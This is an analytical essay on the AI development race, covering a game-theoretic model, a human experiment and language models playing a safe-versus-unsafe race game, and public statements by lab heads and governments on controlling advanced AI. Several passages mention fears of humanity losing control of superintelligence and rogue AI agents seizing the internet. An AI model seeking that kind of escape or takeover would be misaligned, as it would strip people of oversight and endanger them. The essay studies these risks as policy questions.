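The models describe players who work out the best response to a danger and to a rival, but real people may do neither. Researchers have begun to test this with a race game simple enough to play online. Developers and governments have also said a lot in public about whether anyone can control advanced AI.

### The game behind the experiments

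The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which studies it with evolutionary game theory. Each player follows a fixed rule rather than calculating, and higher-earning rules spread because other players copy them.

In each round of the race, a team develops either safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is s times as fast but risks a setback that destroys the team's own earnings. The risk grows with the share of rounds in which the team was unsafe, reaching a maximum of p if it was unsafe in every round. Some teams always develop safely, some always develop unsafely, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

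If the prize for winning far exceeds what teams earn along the way, two thresholds matter.

1. Two unsafe teams reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps it with a probability of only 1 − p. Safe development is therefore better for both when s(1 − p) is below 1, or p is above 1 − 1/s.
2. For safe development to spread, it must also earn more when half the population is unsafe. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, again s times as fast and with a probability of 1 − p. Safe teams earn more only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

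If s is 1.5, the thresholds for p, the probability that a team taking no precautions suffers a setback, are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe development spreads even though every team would do better if all were safe. Below 33 percent, unsafe development still spreads but leaves the teams better off, so Han and colleagues think that regulation could do harm there. Default control (f) corresponds to 1 − p, the probability of avoiding a setback without precautions, so the dilemma arises when f is between 0.22 and 0.67.

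### How people played

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which people played a version of this game for money. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Each played one race against one other person, both acting as companies.

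A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

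The winner then faced a risk of a setback equal to the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe. A setback wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. The loser faced no risk and kept the earnings from each round. Players learned the maximum risk from the instructions. It was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on their group.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices in the evolutionary model |
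|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% |

The last column comes from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han use for this game. At the model's standard settings, unsafe play almost disappears as the risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, but people behaved the same at both levels. The model comes close to the human results only if success has little influence on which rules players copy.

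Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered the prediction that people would act more safely at a 90 percent risk than at 60 percent. When that prediction failed, they added a group with a 10 percent risk, which made unsafe choices about eight percentage points more often than the others. This is a small response to a large difference in danger, and the comparison itself is unreliable. The 10 percent group played later than the others, and 69 percent of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

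The rules may explain part of the weak response. A lead of half a step wins the whole prize, so a single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that choice carries a risk of 10 percent and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 units to 99. Players therefore had a strong reason to be unsafe at least once at any of the three risk levels. The smallest lead also decides the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

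Willingness to take risks doesn't explain the unsafe choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Players who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to develop unsafely.

The rival's last choice mattered more. For a player who had just been safe and was level with the rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.9 times as high after an unsafe choice by the rival as after a safe one. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered form of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

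The evidence on how falling behind affects players' choices is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for a player who was one step ahead than for one who was level. But this result is statistically significant only when the analysis also includes each player's first move. Among players who had just been unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they describe them as exploratory. The results are compatible with Stafford and colleagues' account, in which a competitor who is behind cuts corners to catch up, but they don't establish it.

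### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues gave the game to seven language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for its Claude Opus 5, compared with 56 percent for people.

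Each model also tended to repeat the same patterns of play. The researchers grouped all the sequences of play by similarity and found eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. The models also differed in what they responded to. For two of the Gemini models, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the stated risk, which had made little difference to people. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, the best predictor was the rival's last move.

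In races with three to five players, a short description of the company's executive had a large effect. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it made unsafe choices 6 percent of the time if the prompt described a cautious executive and 63 percent if it described a bold one. The description also changed the effect of race position. With no description, GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often in last place than in the lead (33 versus 20 percent), but with a bold executive it was unsafe less often in last place (50 versus 63 percent).

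Some of the models probably did not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. They also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told different stories around the same game. The story affected Qwen's choices when P stood for safe, but not when Q did. Choices like these are very weak evidence of how AI systems would advise a government in a real race.

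### What the experiments leave out

Neither experiment required players to form a belief about control. The instructions gave both players the same risk figure, so neither could be more optimistic than the other or suspect the other of being more optimistic. Yet in the models, such differences cause much of the harm.

The setback also hit only the winner. A player who held back gave up the prize but escaped the danger, whereas in most of the race models a careless winner ruins everyone. The experiments therefore can't show whether people disregard a shared disaster when they expect a rival to race anyway, and Tan's account of preemption depends on that effect. Han and colleagues report that their thresholds stay the same when teams share a setback, probably because a setback in their game can only take away earnings, and a team that has lost a winner-takes-all race has hardly any left. People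 facing a real disaster would have much more to lose.

Every player also had a rival, so the results don't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. A better test would compare people who race with people who develop alone, give rivals different evidence about the danger, and take away both players' earnings if the winner fails.

### Three doctrines about advanced AI

Because there are no experiments on disputed beliefs, the main evidence about what people think of control is what they say. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Followers of the dominance doctrine expect the first country or company with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others. Followers of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and either die out or permanently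 lose its power. Followers of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work people do now, with large effects on jobs and wealth but without conquest or extinction.

In the race models' terms, the first two groups agree that the prize and the disaster would both be enormous, but they disagree about believed controllability (q). The third group thinks both would be much smaller, so q matters less.

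Amadori and colleagues call the belief that operators can keep control central to the dominance doctrine. At that point they cite OpenAI's announcement of a plan to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI was optimistic about the plan but said that success was not guaranteed, so it was expressing hope about attainable control (k) rather than a confident estimate of it.

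*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* often quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner as a believer in dominance. It recounts his 2024 argument that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of that lead for extra safety work. On this view, control depends partly on the margin of victory, so q is high for a winner who is well ahead and lower for one who is only just ahead. Someone who holds this view has reason to race hard early on, but also to fear the close finish that may result if both sides race hard.

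Amadori and colleagues admit that many experts hedge between the doctrines. One is Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They quote him on the idea that democracies could turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting advantage, but in 2026 he was calling for a slowdown.

### What the heads of laboratories say

At Davos in January 2026, the moderator asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether humanity would get through this stage of AI without destroying itself. According to a transcript from the World Economic Forum, Amodei said people could address this risk if they all worked together, and that science could teach them to "properly control and direct" such systems. He gave no probability there, and his hope that control is attainable depended on cooperation that is missing in a race.

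Hassabis and Amodei said at the same event that they would welcome a pause that everyone joined. Hassabis thought it would take international collaboration, and Amodei said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. The article describes the two as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas Fudenberg and Koh treat the high-risk case as a coordination problem. Amodei's word "enforceable" fits the prisoner's dilemma better, since players in a coordination problem such as a stag hunt mainly need to see each other stop. But he may only have meant that an agreement would be hard to verify.

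The calls became more urgent in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei publicly called on AI firms to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* summarised the leaders' warning as a fear that rogue AI agents could seize the internet, which concerns losing control rather than losing the race.

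### What surveys measure

Surveys give probabilities, which the speeches do not, but they don't directly measure believed controllability. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, while median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that 40 percent thought AI that seeks power was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043.

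Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent risk for a racing state on figures like these. The number is reasonable as an illustration, but it doesn't follow from the survey. The share of researchers who see a risk of at least 10 percent is not a probability of disaster, and someone could derive 5 or 25 percent from the same answers.

Forecasts of catastrophe from such surveys are also hard to convert into q, because they combine the chance that anyone builds superintelligence with the chance that its builder then loses control. Suppose a researcher puts the first at 50 percent and the overall risk of disaster at 10 percent. If superintelligence is the only source of that risk, this researcher thinks a builder would lose control one time in five, which is a q of 0.8. A colleague who is certain that someone will build superintelligence could give the same overall risk with a q of 0.9. Neither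 answer shows how much the risk depends on precautions. Most of the people who answer these surveys also don't decide whether to race.

### What governments say

American officials mostly talk about winning. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

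The slogan depends on the unstated premise that the winner can direct the system. A president could use it after considering the danger and putting q close to 1, but also without ever considering the danger, or while thinking of AI as an ordinary industry in which control was not a serious question. The administration's conduct doesn't settle which is the case, since it has also loosened controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which is odd for a government determined to win at any cost.

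It is harder to tell what Chinese leaders believe about control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. It cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a Chinese race for global dominance almost entirely to people associated with the United States. However, in 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is weak evidence of a government's intentions, and neither the plan nor China's public conduct shows how confident Chinese leaders are of control. China was one of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Americans who argue that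 they must race because China will are therefore assuming something about Chinese beliefs that the public record hardly supports.

### Do the statements reveal the belief?

A developer who says it would prefer a joint pause reveals little about q. Suppose that a controlled victory is worth 1, a disaster −9, and losing to a rival 0, the same as if nobody had built the system. A joint race is then better than a joint pause only if q is above about 0.95, so the statement implies only that the developer puts q below that. If the developer instead minds losing as much as it enjoys winning, it prefers a joint pause at any q below 1, and the statement implies nothing about q. A promise to keep to the pause once rivals had stopped would be slightly more informative, because with these values it makes sense only if q is below 0.9.

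Conduct reveals even less about what developers believe. Against rivals who are already racing, racing is usually the better choice whether q is 0.5 or 0.95, so two laboratories with very different beliefs could behave identically. A common accusation is that laboratory heads who warn of disaster while building AI can't really believe their warnings. They might be insincere, but the models show that sincere people could do the same. Their behaviour after a rival had verifiably stopped would distinguish the sincere from the insincere.

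Developers also have motives for what they say. A company in the lead gains from a slowdown that preserves its position, and one that needs investors gains from sounding sure of its technology. The first motive is a reason to overstate risk and the second is a reason to understate it, so one can't correct for them by assuming that all stated risks are too high or all too low.

These statements also don't show whether developers trust their own control more than their rivals'. At Davos, Amodei spoke of what people in general could learn, and Coxon accused both of his former employers alike. Aschenbrenner's argument comes closest to a comparison, but it is about what a country could do with a large lead rather than whose engineers are better. The saviour premium, the extra reason to deploy first when one trusts oneself more, can be decisive when a developer's estimates of its own control and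 its rival's differ by a single percentage point. People are unlikely to state beliefs that precisely in public, so this part of the theory remains almost untested.

### Rising concern and a continuing race

Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control is rising, which brings a moratorium on superintelligence closer. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to share the results of safety tests. Britain and the United States then founded AI safety institutes, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network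 of them.

The evidence is more mixed than this list suggests. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the staff cuts that followed removed most of the federal employees working on AI, including some in safety. The opinion polls don't establish a trend either. In 2023, 43 percent of respondents to one poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and 61 percent of Americans in another thought that AI threatened humanity's future. In 2025, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The three polls asked different questions, so the rising percentages may reflect only the wording.

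Laboratory heads' demands have clearly grown stronger. In 2023 they signed a sentence about priorities, and in 2026 several of them backed a slowdown. It is less certain whether their q has fallen, since none of these statements includes a probability to compare across years. They may think control is less likely than before, or they may think it is as likely as before but expect the dangerous systems sooner.

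On the opposite reading, the race itself produces all this concern. The systems that frighten people also make the prize look real, so warnings and investment rise together. Three years of warnings have not stopped anyone. A government that hears that AI agents could seize the internet may conclude that it must have them first.

Roussel and colleagues' model fits both readings so far. For two equal states, once the cost of disaster passes the first threshold, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. States that were already racing when their concern began to rise could keep racing until the cost passed the second threshold, which is more than five times as high. Rising concern may therefore have made a moratorium possible without making it likely.

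It also matters whose concern has risen. In the models, one confident state is enough to keep a race going, so a race could continue even if researchers, voters and company heads all became more worried, as long as the people who decide for the most confident government did not. The experiment with human players offers a faint hint about what might change such a state's behavior. Players barely reacted to a higher stated risk and reacted somewhat more to what their rival had just done. If governments behave at all similarly, a country's visible restraint might influence its rival more than another alarming forecast would.

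So far, few people seem to expect such restraint to last. In December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, Amodei said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he questioned whether an agreement would hold. He preferred measures such as national regulation and chip export controls, which would slow development everywhere without relying on a promise to stop.
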